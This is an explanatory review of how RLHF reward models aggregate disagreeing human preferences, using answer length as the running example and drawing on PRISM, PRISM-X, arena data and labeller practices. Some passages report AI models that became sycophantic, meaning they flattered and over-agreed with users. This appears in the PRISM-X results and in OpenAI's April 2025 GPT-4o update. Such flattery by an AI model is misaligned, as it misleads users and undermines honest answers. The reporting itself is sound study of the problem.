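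The same mathematics applies to arenas that rank models with Bradley–Terry scores. Gölz and colleagues worry especially about Chatbot Arena's practice of showing new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking depends on which pairs voters see.

Actual losses may be much smaller than these bounds. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as a measure of benefit, and simulated one vote from each person used in training. Everyone always voted for the coffee they had rated higher, a case where the theoretical bound is infinite. The paper compared results for six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.28 under Nash learning, compared with 1.12 when the four coffees were served equally often.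 Training had raised the average benefit for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. A version that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced the worst-served group's distortion to 1.08, but it required knowing which groups each person belonged to.

Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing how to answer a question, and the researchers picked some of the groups because their tastes were unusual. Still, the result suggests that pooling may cause a modest overall loss in ordinary cases, with most of it falling on particular groups.

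### When the model overrules a unanimous vote

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, also judge voting rules by whether the rules meet basic conditions called axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the method must return that ranking.

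In the example with 51 and 49 people, Borda count violates majority consistency. Majorities rank the answers short, long, very long, but Borda count puts the long answer first. Whether a majority of 51 ought to prevail is an ethical question, and this failure may not trouble everyone. Borda count does at least respect unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, A does at least as well as B against every other answer.

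Ge and colleagues showed that Bradley–Terry can lose even this property when a reward model has to score answers outside its training data. They assumed that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, with the same weights for all answers. They also assumed that every voter supplies a full ranking that some such sum could produce. Under these assumptions, they constructed a case in which every voter prefers A to B but the fitted model scores B higher. The result holds for a broad class of convex loss functions, which includes other common ways of fitting scores.

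A reward model can misrank a pair that everyone agrees on because the same weights must fit every comparison. If length is one of the features, changing its weight to correct one pair also changes the score gap in every other pair whose answers differ in length. A unanimous pair whose features barely differ contributes little to the total loss, so the model with the best overall fit may get that pair wrong and do better on pairs that differ more.

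The proof shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. Modern reward models also learn features instead of using fixed ones, though Halpern, Micha and colleagues cite later work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to richer kinds of model. Ge and colleagues designed an alternative based on Copeland's rule that meets both axioms within the same linear setting. It cannot always produce the ranking a developer would want, because there may be no linear or even polynomial function of the features that gives that ranking, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes.

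### Keeping the disagreement in the score

One simple fix is to train the reward model using information about how contested each comparison is. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, first checked how well an existing reward model tracked the share of people who would prefer each answer, using 150 pairs and three annotators' estimates of how ten people would vote. The correlation was 0.80 for questions with one correct answer and 0.57 for questions with several. They then changed the loss to −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where m is 1 for a unanimous pair and 0 for an even split, so that training pushes scores further apart when people agree. The correlation for questions with several correct answers rose to 0.63. This method needs several votes on each pair. Padmakumar and colleagues got theirs from a language model, whose votes may poorly reflect how people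 disagree.

Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which labellers picked the more helpful answer in one part and the more harmless one in the other. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in score when the model was trained only on the helpfulness votes, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness votes, and 53% when it was trained on both. So the method could detect that something divided the votes, even though the data didn't identify it.

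A developer can use the distribution cautiously by judging each answer on the low end of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that used the lowest 1% of each distribution did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two points lower. Applied to length, this method would favour answers that few people strongly dislike, even if few love them.

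This approach works on ordinary anonymous comparisons, but those comparisons can't fully determine the distributions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every average score and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. They solve this by adding two rough labels to individual answers, one for whether the answer meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. Arena voters who choose "both are bad" already supply something similar. Fang and colleagues used labels from other reward models and from AI judges, so their experiments don't show how well people's own labels would work.

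### Several rewards instead of one

A developer can also train several reward models that score answers differently. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues call a set of rewards pairwise calibrated if the share of them, by weight, that scores A above B matches the share of people who prefer A to B. In the shirt example, rewards with 60% of the weight would score the long answer higher. The developer could train a policy on each reward and then show the user several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its reward's weight. If each policy followed its reward closely, picking at random would produce long answers about 60% of the time, not 98%.

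The set of rewards can be fairly small, since its size needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε to keep the average squared error below ε, though finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general. The method needs several votes on each pair but doesn't need to know who cast them. Because it matches only vote shares, it would give the same mixture for a population whose members all mildly prefer long answers as for one split into two groups with firm, opposing preferences, if the vote shares were the same. The rewards therefore represent possible points of view and need not correspond to any real group.

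Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do try to find the groups. Their method alternates between sorting labellers by their apparent preferences and fitting a reward to each group. It then trains the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. They illustrate the need for this with film reviews, where a majority wanted positive text and didn't care about length, and a minority wanted concise text and didn't care how positive it was. A policy trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but didn't make it concise, even though text that was both would have satisfied both groups.

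A developer needs several votes from each labeller, or some other information about them, to sort labellers in this way. Protecting the worst-off group also requires comparing benefits between groups. Each group's votes reveal only the differences between its own scores, so the developer can't tell from them which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this kind of ambiguity, and they favour the plain average.

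In practice, judging answers only by their effect on the worst-off group can also let a trivial annoyance outweigh a substantial benefit to the majority. Suppose the short answer gives everyone a benefit of zero, while the long answer gives 60 people a gain of 2 and 40 people a loss of 0.1. This rule would favor the short answer.

### Two votes from the same person

Many of these difficulties shrink if the developer knows which votes came from the same person. Suppose each labeller compares a short and a long answer to two similar questions, and makes each choice independently. If everyone leans mildly towards long answers, choosing them 60% of the time, a person's two choices match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If people are split into two firm camps, each person's choices always match. If 20 people insist on long answers and 80 toss a coin, the two choices match 60% of the time overall.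 The long answer gets 60% of the votes in each case, but the developer can tell the populations apart by how often the choices match.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues report more general results of this kind. In some models of how preferences vary, comparing two pairs of answers per person is enough to identify the whole mix of preferences, and so is asking people to pick the best of three answers. How long people take to choose can also help show how much they care. Shirali and colleagues used paired votes from the same person to estimate how much people disagree about two answers, then used this estimate to make an approximate correction to DPO. An exact correction needs a vote from every type of user on every pair and can learn only from pairs on which all types agree. To learn from the rest, a developer would have to train separate reward models.

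## How much individuals differ about length, and whether a model can learn it

Anonymous votes can't show whether the 40 people in 100 who preferred the 60-word answer about the shirt would choose the shorter answer again. PRISM, a public dataset, links every rating to the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants completed a survey about what they wanted from AI. Most then had about six conversations, two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial.

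After each opening prompt, participants saw answers from up to four of 21 models. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. *PEARL* (2026) calls PRISM the only public dataset in which each person rates several models' answers to the same prompt on a scale and also completes a survey of their preferences.

To keep length from affecting the ratings, Kirk and Whitefield's team told every model to answer in 50 words or fewer, which also spared participants some reading. The median answer was slightly over the limit, at 57 words. A typical PRISM answer is therefore about as long as the short answer about the shirt, and the 300-word answer is far outside the range that participants judged.

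### What people rewarded and what they said they wanted

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) re-analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings from 1,396 people and found that length was more strongly associated with scores than any other feature it measured. The analysis compared answers to the same prompt, allowing for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher. The figure was 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings, while refusals and disclaimers were associated with a score 2.14 points lower. The association with length was weaker, at 1.84 points, later in conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model.

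PRISM's survey had no question about length, but it covered broader qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Participants' relative priorities among these did not detectably predict how much they rewarded longer answers. They did perceive longer answers as more factual, but an answer's density of names and numbers, a crude measure of how many facts it contains for its length, had almost no relation to how factual it seemed. A developer therefore can't infer much about how long an answer someone wants from their saying that they care about facts.

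Participants' written comments were more informative. Chen and colleagues searched them for requests about length. They found at least one request for a shorter answer from 7% of people, and at least one for a longer answer from 24%. The true shares are probably higher, because a human coder's check suggested that the search missed about four in five such requests. The 50-word limit must have encouraged people to ask for longer answers.

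People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight when rating, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. By the fitted estimate, asking for shorter answers in all their other conversations would lower the weight a person gives to length by 6.16 points, enough to cancel the average of 5.56. Hardly anyone was that consistent, so this is an extrapolation. But the association was still present, though weaker, when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so complaints about length help predict later ratings.

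### How far people differ

Some people use the whole slider and others only part of it, so Chen and colleagues also rescaled each person's ratings by how widely that person usually spread them. On this scale, the average weight on length was 0.23. The standard deviation across people was 0.17, the widest stable spread for any of the 12 features.

If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people would tend to reward shorter answers, because zero is 0.23/0.17, or about 1.35, standard deviations below the average. Another 9% would reward length at least twice as strongly as the average person, and half of all people would have weights between about 0.12 and 0.34. These shares are inferred from the published average and standard deviation, and nobody has identified which people fall into each group.

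The 9% also depends heavily on the estimated spread. The evidence for some stable spread is good under the researchers' statistical model. The test statistic was 103 in the real data and never rose above 8 in 200 simulated datasets without stable differences. But a second method, which makes fewer assumptions, gave a range that included zero spread. Its central estimate was a standard deviation of about 2.4 rating points around the average of 5.56, which would put the share who reward shorter answers at about 1%.

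Each person's preference for length also varied between conversations, by about as much as people differed from each other. If we again assume normal distributions, the two kinds of variation together suggest that people would reward the shorter answer in about 17% of conversations. Part of this variation depends on the request. Length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, so someone who wants brief instructions for removing a stain may well want a fuller answer about a political dispute.

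The PRISM ratings suggest that a single label for the length a person prefers, such as short, medium or long, would often be wrong even for the person who chose it. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) uses these three options as an example of a simple preference, which it contrasts with political views.

### Why six conversations are too few

A developer who knows that people differ about length still has to estimate each person's preference. Suppose a participant gives the longest of four answers 80 points and the shortest 40. They may like length, or the longest answer may have been the only one that dealt with their question. Such coincidences would mostly cancel out over hundreds of conversations, but with only six they can easily hide a modest preference about length.

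Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the person's weight on length separately in each. The two estimates had a correlation of only 0.02. The researchers then simulated participants who did differ by the estimated amount, and the same procedure gave a correlation of only 0.04. Doubling the differences between people raised it to just 0.13. The low correlation in the real data is therefore weak evidence that people have no stable tastes.

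A correlation of 0.04 means that about 4% of the variation in the estimates reflects lasting differences between people, and the rest is noise. Raising that share to 50% would take about 65 conversations per person, according to a standard formula for how reliability grows with the amount of data. A better estimation method might need fewer.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether personal information could help predict which of two answers someone would rate higher. A pooled model, which treated everyone alike, was right for 65.8% of pairs. The seven-billion-parameter reward model in *PEBS* (2026) reached a similar 64.0% for people outside its training data, although on a different set of PRISM pairs.

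| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Person's comments in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Person's own weights on length and other features | −0.02 |
| Person's stated priorities | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| More flexible pooled model, no personal information | +1.11 |

The best personal information would correct about one prediction in 770. Adding information can make predictions worse, as it did with demographics, because the model also learns patterns that occur only by chance.

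This test may understate how much people differ. Someone with a weight of 0.10 and someone with a weight of 0.40 will both tend to prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers, so the pooled model is right about both. Using a person's own weight changes the prediction only if that person prefers shorter answers or the choice is close. The personal weights slightly improved predictions of the scores people gave but did not make the predicted order of the answers more accurate.

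Other researchers report much larger gains. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a personalised reward model that learns from a few of each user's past choices. On a subset of Chatbot Arena prepared for this purpose, its accuracy rose from 59.8% with one example per user to 72.7% with three, and a fourth did not raise it further. If three choices are enough, six conversations should be too.

The choice of test cases probably explains much of the difference. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes how to build such a benchmark from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The benchmark keeps only users with at least five comparisons, questions that an AI model classifies as suitable for personalisation, and pairs of answers on which five AI judges strongly disagree. This removes most of the cases where nearly everyone would make the same choice and personal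 information can't help. A method could therefore do well on these test cases and still add almost nothing across all of a person's questions. The gains also cover every kind of taste, so they don't show that a method can learn from three choices how long someone wants an answer to be.

### Training a model for each person

Predicting ratings of old answers is an indirect test of personalisation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, instead trained models on the PRISM ratings and invited the original participants back in September 2025 to try them. The 530 who returned came from 52 countries, and each compared four models:

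- the base model, an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters;
- a pooled model, which was the base model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- a personalised model, trained on the same ratings with a record of who gave them;
- a prompted model, which was a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions.

The personalised model works by placing ten learned vectors in front of each prompt. These act like ten invisible words that describe the user. Each user's vectors are a weighted mixture of a set that all users share, so the model has to learn only the mixture for each person. Training minimises this quantity:

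α × (DPO loss with the user's own vectors) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with generic vectors)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much training emphasises the individual. The generic vectors capture what users have in common, and the model can use them for a new user.

The method comes from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). One of that paper's tests used simulated preferences, with about 2,300 training comparisons for each of ten workers. The PRISM data that *PEBS* used contained only about 19 comparisons per person. PRISM-X was therefore a hard test of the method, but a realistic one, since few users will ever rate thousands of answers.

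Participants wrote one prompt in each of four areas, saw answers from all four models without knowing which was which, and picked their favourite. Random choices would give each model 25% of the picks. The table shows the results and a calculation of how far length could explain them.

| Model | Average first answer (characters) | Share of first choices | Odds relative to base | Odds predicted from length alone | Odds after adjusting for length |
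|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 355 | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Pooled | 355 | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Base | 306 | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompted | 262 | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The fifth column uses an estimate by Kirk and colleagues that each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favourite by 1.57, with tone and specificity held constant. The pooled and personalised models wrote 49 characters more than the base model, or about eight words. If the estimate applies to such a small difference, the extra length alone would multiply the odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. This would account for most of the pooled model's advantage and somewhat more than half of the personalised model's. The last column gives the researchers' own adjustment, which leaves the pooled model level with the base model.

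Length explains the prompted model's poor result almost completely. Its answers were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which predicts odds of 0.82, and the observed odds were 0.80. The descriptions seem to have made the answers shorter, and participants marked them down for it. So the result is weak evidence about whether describing a user to a model can work. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they used small models and basic prompts.

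PRISM limited answers to 50 words so that length would not affect people's preferences, but training on the resulting ratings still made the models' first answers 16% longer. The limit narrowed the differences in length, but participants favored the longer answers anyway, and the models learned that preference.

### The small margin for personal data

The personalised model did slightly better than the pooled one. Its odds of being the first choice were about 12% higher, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. After a full conversation, participants rated it 1.46 points higher out of 100 and said they would pay ten cents a week more for it, but there was no clear difference in how often they ranked it first.

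Average length doesn't explain this margin, since both models' answers averaged 355 characters. The personalised model may have learned something else about its users. It could also still have adapted to individual tastes in length, by writing more for some people and less for others.

The personalised model still led the base model after the adjustment for length, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that personal data brings benefits beyond longer text. The first choices support that reading, but the final rankings count against it, because after the same adjustment the pooled and personalised models both had odds of 1.19 relative to the base model. The adjustment is less trustworthy for the final rankings, however, because people talk longer with a model they like, so the length of a whole conversation is partly a result of their preference.

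The training also changed how the models behaved towards people. On a ten-point scale, an AI grader scored both trained models 0.50 points higher than the two untrained ones for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. It also scored them 0.46 points higher for being specific and 0.63 points higher for acting like a friend.

Participants rewarded all of these traits, even after an adjustment for length. When each change is multiplied by its estimated effect on ratings, specificity accounts for about 2.2 points of the trained models' advantage, length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and friendliness for 0.7. These figures are rough because the traits are correlated, but they suggest that length was a large part of what people rewarded over a whole conversation, second to specificity. A developer who corrected only for length would therefore not remove the sycophancy.

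### Letting people ask for the length they want

A simpler way to learn how long an answer someone wants is to ask them. According to Kirk and colleagues, most products personalise their answers through custom instructions, which the user writes once, or through a memory of earlier conversations. In both cases the product adds text about the user to the instructions the model reads before it replies. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it also gave developers a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels.

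People seem comfortable with being asked about their preferences. PRISM-X participants gave personalisation methods based on their own statements and ratings an average acceptability of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from data such as demographics or chat history. When shown the instructions for an ideal AI that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

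To learn how much users want to read, a product has to ask them about length. Judging by the PRISM survey, asking them to rate the importance of accuracy or creativity will reveal little about this. Chen and colleagues suggest asking directly about length, and the match between people's comments and their later ratings supports this. But participants made those comments after reading particular answers, and nobody has yet shown that a general question, asked in advance, would work as well.

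Models follow rough requests about length better than exact ones, partly because they are poor at counting. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in five length ranges, the average length fell within the requested range each time. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o wrote the required number of sentences 73% of the time and the required number of paragraphs 87% of the time, while it obeyed a ban on commas every time. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) works around poor counting by having the model write a visible countdown as it goes. *LARFT* (2026) instead trains models on requests for anything from 10 to 4,000 words.

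These failures matter little to most users. Someone who wants a short answer about a stain will be content with 50 words or 70, as long as they don't get 300. A more practical problem is that the model has to follow the request for brevity along with other instructions, and a product's hidden instructions can be long. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, including a word limit, and found that models obeyed the full set less often as the number of rules grew.

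*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models followed a preference most closely when the user stated it directly, and less closely when it was implicit in the user's writing style or in a remark about a past experience. The drop was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, perhaps because preferences in any form had little effect on the other models. A user who writes "keep answers under 100 words" will probably get shorter answers than one who mentions that the last reply took ages to read.

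A fixed setting can't be right for every question, even if the model follows it perfectly. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents remember how people like to interact, reviews earlier research on verbosity, tone and similar preferences. Most of those studies found no single best setting, because what suited people varied with the task, the circumstances and their own knowledge of the subject. A user who chooses "brief" with recipes and stains in mind may get too little when they ask about a medical diagnosis. They can easily ask for more if they notice that something is missing.

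### A good average, or a poor view of the individual

On one reading of this evidence, the average serves most people well. If the 9% estimate is about right, roughly nine in ten people lean the same way. Pooled training gave PRISM-X participants most of the benefit of personalised training, even though they came from 52 countries and had discussed their values and controversial subjects. On this view, people who want something different can ask for it, and developers would gain more from better pooled models than from personal ones.

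The other reading is that present methods can't yet detect individual differences. The best argument for it comes from the simulations by Chen and colleagues, which show that real differences of the estimated size would be nearly undetectable in six conversations. The failure to predict individual choices is therefore weak evidence that people are alike. Written comments added some information to the ratings, and results like those of *P-GenRM* suggest that personal data does help when people disagree.

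The first reading is more convincing about the direction of the preference. Given two answers of around 50 or 60 words, most people probably do prefer the slightly longer one, and a model that assumes so will rarely be wrong. But two people who both prefer 60 words to 50 might have different limits on how long an answer should be. Their preferences might diverge at 100 words or at 500, and PRISM can't be used to detect this because its answers were all short. The 300-word answer about the shirt is in the range where their tastes could differ most, and finding out whether they do would take repeated ratings of answers that long from the same people.

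## Who the labellers are, and what changes when they change

PRISM's participants came from 75 countries. The people whose choices train commercial models are usually a narrower group. The developer chooses whom to recruit, tells them what to reward, screens out those who fail a test, and gives some of them far more work than others. Even before training begins, each of these steps can change how much length counts in the labellers' choices.

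### Recruitment

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

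Anthropic's first large pool of labellers was American. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired experienced workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and later some from Upwork. Its researchers had also tried MTurk's international workforce but thought its work was worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. According to Chalkidis's *Decoding Alignment* (2025), about 80% of the labellers were 45 or younger and more than 70% had a degree.

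*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) treats education and excellent English as normal requirements for labellers. These requirements may produce a pool of labellers who favour longer answers than many users want. In the earlier example of the shirt, the tablecloth and the carpet, the value of a long answer depended on c, the effort of reading it, and that effort is smaller for a fluent graduate than for someone who reads English slowly. This is an inference, since neither company appears to have measured the effect.

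The people who write the prompts also shape the data. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers trying out its models on a web page called the Playground. For much of the project, those customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. Anthropic's labellers wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they had meant. But they were paid to chat, and probably few of them had a real problem they needed to solve.

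### Instructions

The published excerpt of OpenAI's instructions to labellers lists avoiding "overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. That excerpt comes from the final evaluations, and the wording changed during the project, so the labellers who produced the training data may have read something different.

OpenAI also told labellers to reward humility about what one can know. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on questions with clear answers. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and went through the factors involved. They didn't test this explanation by changing the instruction, but an instruction that never mentions length could plausibly make answers longer in this way.

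Some developers explicitly ask labellers to favour brevity. Chalkidis lists conciseness among the criteria Alibaba gave labellers for its Qwen 2.5 models. Each labeller still has to judge whether an answer is concise.

Anthropic gave less guidance and mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for lighter checking. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Links and extra paragraphs can both make an answer look better supported if workers don't click the links or read the text closely.

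Labellers can also read the same instruction differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A labeller who takes it to mean informative might choose the 300-word answer about the shirt, while one who takes it to mean actionable might choose the 60-word one. Each could choose the same way every time, so a consistency test would not reveal that they understood the word differently. The developer would have to ask them how they read it.

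### Screening

OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them for the training work. It checked how often they agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, aiming for at least 75%. It also graded answers the candidates wrote to delicate prompts.

Hiring labellers for their agreement with researchers can select for the researchers' taste, even though agreement seems like a neutral measure of quality. Suppose a test has 20 comparisons. In eight of them the two answers differ mainly in length, and the researchers picked the shorter one. Two candidates each agree with the researchers on 11 of the other 12. The first picks the shorter answer in six of the eight and scores 17 out of 20 (85%). The second picks the longer answer in six of the eight and scores 13 (65%). The researchers hire the first candidate, and so unintentionally select for a preference for short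 answers. If they had preferred the longer answers, they would have hired the second.

Screening labellers does not necessarily produce a more uniform group. To check its results, OpenAI hired a second set of labellers from the same suppliers without screening them. The unscreened labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes agreement with other labellers and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for labellers. Some teams keep checking agreement with experts throughout a project. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, 70 full-time workers at first disagreed with the researchers about matters such as how far a wrong answer counts as harmful. The researchers required 90% agreement before accepting a batch, and discussed problem cases almost daily for part of the project. Over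 two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The workers may have come to understand harm better, or they may have learned what the researchers would say. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which used the same 90% threshold, warns that aiming for complete agreement could add the research team's own biases.

Anthropic chose which workers to keep by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, not by agreement. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor. Labels from a pool chosen this way reflect more of the workers' own taste for length, but also more carelessness. As Coyne argues, whether that is a fault depends on the role the developer wants labellers to have.

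People don't always agree with their own earlier judgements, so perfect agreement would be an odd target. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers in a second session. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases, rising to 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and falling to 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

Because slight preferences were so unreliable, the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models. Anthropic similarly dropped comparisons in which the labeller had chosen the weakest level of preference. Such a filter would reduce the influence of length if most people only slightly prefer longer answers, and increase it if those who prefer them do so strongly. Neither group reported which effect its filter had.

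### Share of the work

A few labellers can supply most of the data, even when the pool is much larger. About 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data at the stage when the company reviewed their work.

A labeller who casts 4% of the votes can noticeably change what the model learns. Suppose that labeller always picks the long answer and everyone else splits evenly between long and short. The long answer then gets 52% of the votes, and in the simplified case with two answers and β at 0.1, the policy learns to write it 69% of the time. Real training is more complicated, but a developer would still want to know whether a two-point lean came from the whole pool or from one person.

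OpenAI had a related problem because, to save money, it usually assigned only one contractor to each comparison. Nobody could outvote that contractor or tell afterwards whether the choice was common.

### What developers disclose now

We know these details because OpenAI and Anthropic published them in 2022. Chalkidis examined the documents for six model families from five companies and asked ten questions about each family, including how the company hired its labellers and how it used their choices. Chalkidis found detailed answers for the early models in three of the six families, and most of the information dated from 2022 and 2023.

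Developers stopped publishing information about the labellers themselves first. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons and described tests of grammar, reading and writing, though these may have been only for the people who wrote example answers. It did not report how many labellers it had or who they were. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) concludes that major developers virtually stopped reporting on labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022.

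More recent documents fit that pattern. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) lists, among its training data, information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and its card for GPT-5.6 (2026) uses the same phrase. That phrase covers everything from a thumbs-up to a textbook solution, and readers can't tell how much of each there was.

Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 each have a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a site that keeps records of companies' published policies, reproduces the corresponding paragraph from the card for Claude Opus 4.8. In that paragraph, Anthropic commits to using platforms that pay workers fairly and provide safe workplaces, but does not say how many workers there are, where they live or what they are told to prefer.

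Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline in reporting, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and agents, and the replacement of human feedback with feedback from models. The last would leave less to report about labellers. But since 2023, journalists have described large outsourced labelling operations, mostly in poorer countries, so the decline in reporting doesn't mean that human labellers are no longer used.

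### Arena voters and product users

Arenas give developers unpaid labellers with almost no recruitment, instructions or screening. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place Chatbot Arena score for its Llama 4 Maverick model. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd.

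The two versions presumably shared their pretraining, so most of that gap probably came from what Meta did afterwards. But the experimental version differed in tone and formatting as well as length, so the ranking can't show how much each contributed.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the arena before the release. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still be expected to score about two standard errors above its true level. If the versions did differ, choosing the top scorer would favour whatever voters liked, including length. A company can therefore use arena votes to shape a model without training on them. The same paper found that training on them also helps, with relative gains of up to 112% on an arena-style test.

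Companies can also train models on feedback from their users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and found that the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. That May, it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

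OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does show two groups disagreeing. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, while the users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users.

OpenAI's account was about flattery, not length, and there are reasons to expect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reward length less than arena votes do. A user rates one answer without a fuller answer beside it to show what is missing, and may rate it after trying the advice. But judging by compar:IA, very few users rate answers. Those who do may not be typical, and someone who uses the product all day can rate far more answers than someone who asks one question.

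### Experts

Companies also pay doctors, lawyers and other specialists to judge answers. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* tended to choose the longer answer, as arena voters do. Specialists need less explained, so they might want shorter answers, but they are also better at noticing what an answer has left out, which could make them want longer ones.

The most informative evidence comes from law. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared legal work that the researchers had produced at different quality levels, such as "good" and "excellent". They tended to prefer the better piece, but it was often longer too. So the researchers took 300 comparisons, generated a new version of the weaker piece that reversed which was longer, and had returning participants judge the new pairs.

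They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the original preference for the better work, measured from the 50% expected from guessing. For example, if participants had picked the better piece 80% of the time, length would account for about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance.

This study is closer than any arena study to the trial of length described earlier, because the researchers changed which answer was longer instead of relying on existing variation. It still doesn't isolate length, because a longer version of a weak piece may add points that make it less weak. The estimate also depends on an assumption about what the reversed comparisons measure. As the researchers note, good legal work often needs length to deal with unusual cases.

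Neither study compares specialists with ordinary labellers, so neither can show whether hiring specialists would shorten a model's answers. MultiPref could, because crowd workers and experts judged the same comparisons. A direct test would use Ferrara and colleagues' method to compare the average length bias in each group.

### AI raters

When a model does the judging, the developer still makes the four choices. The developer picks the model, gives it written rules to apply, and can screen it by checking its verdicts against people's. But one model may do all the judging, with no other labellers to offset its quirks.

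AI raters are now very important. Chalkidis cites reports by the teams behind Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 that models produced most of their training data. An AI rater's standards come partly from its instructions and partly from its training, including any human comparisons it learned from. So the people who made those comparisons still have some influence, even if nobody remembers who they were.

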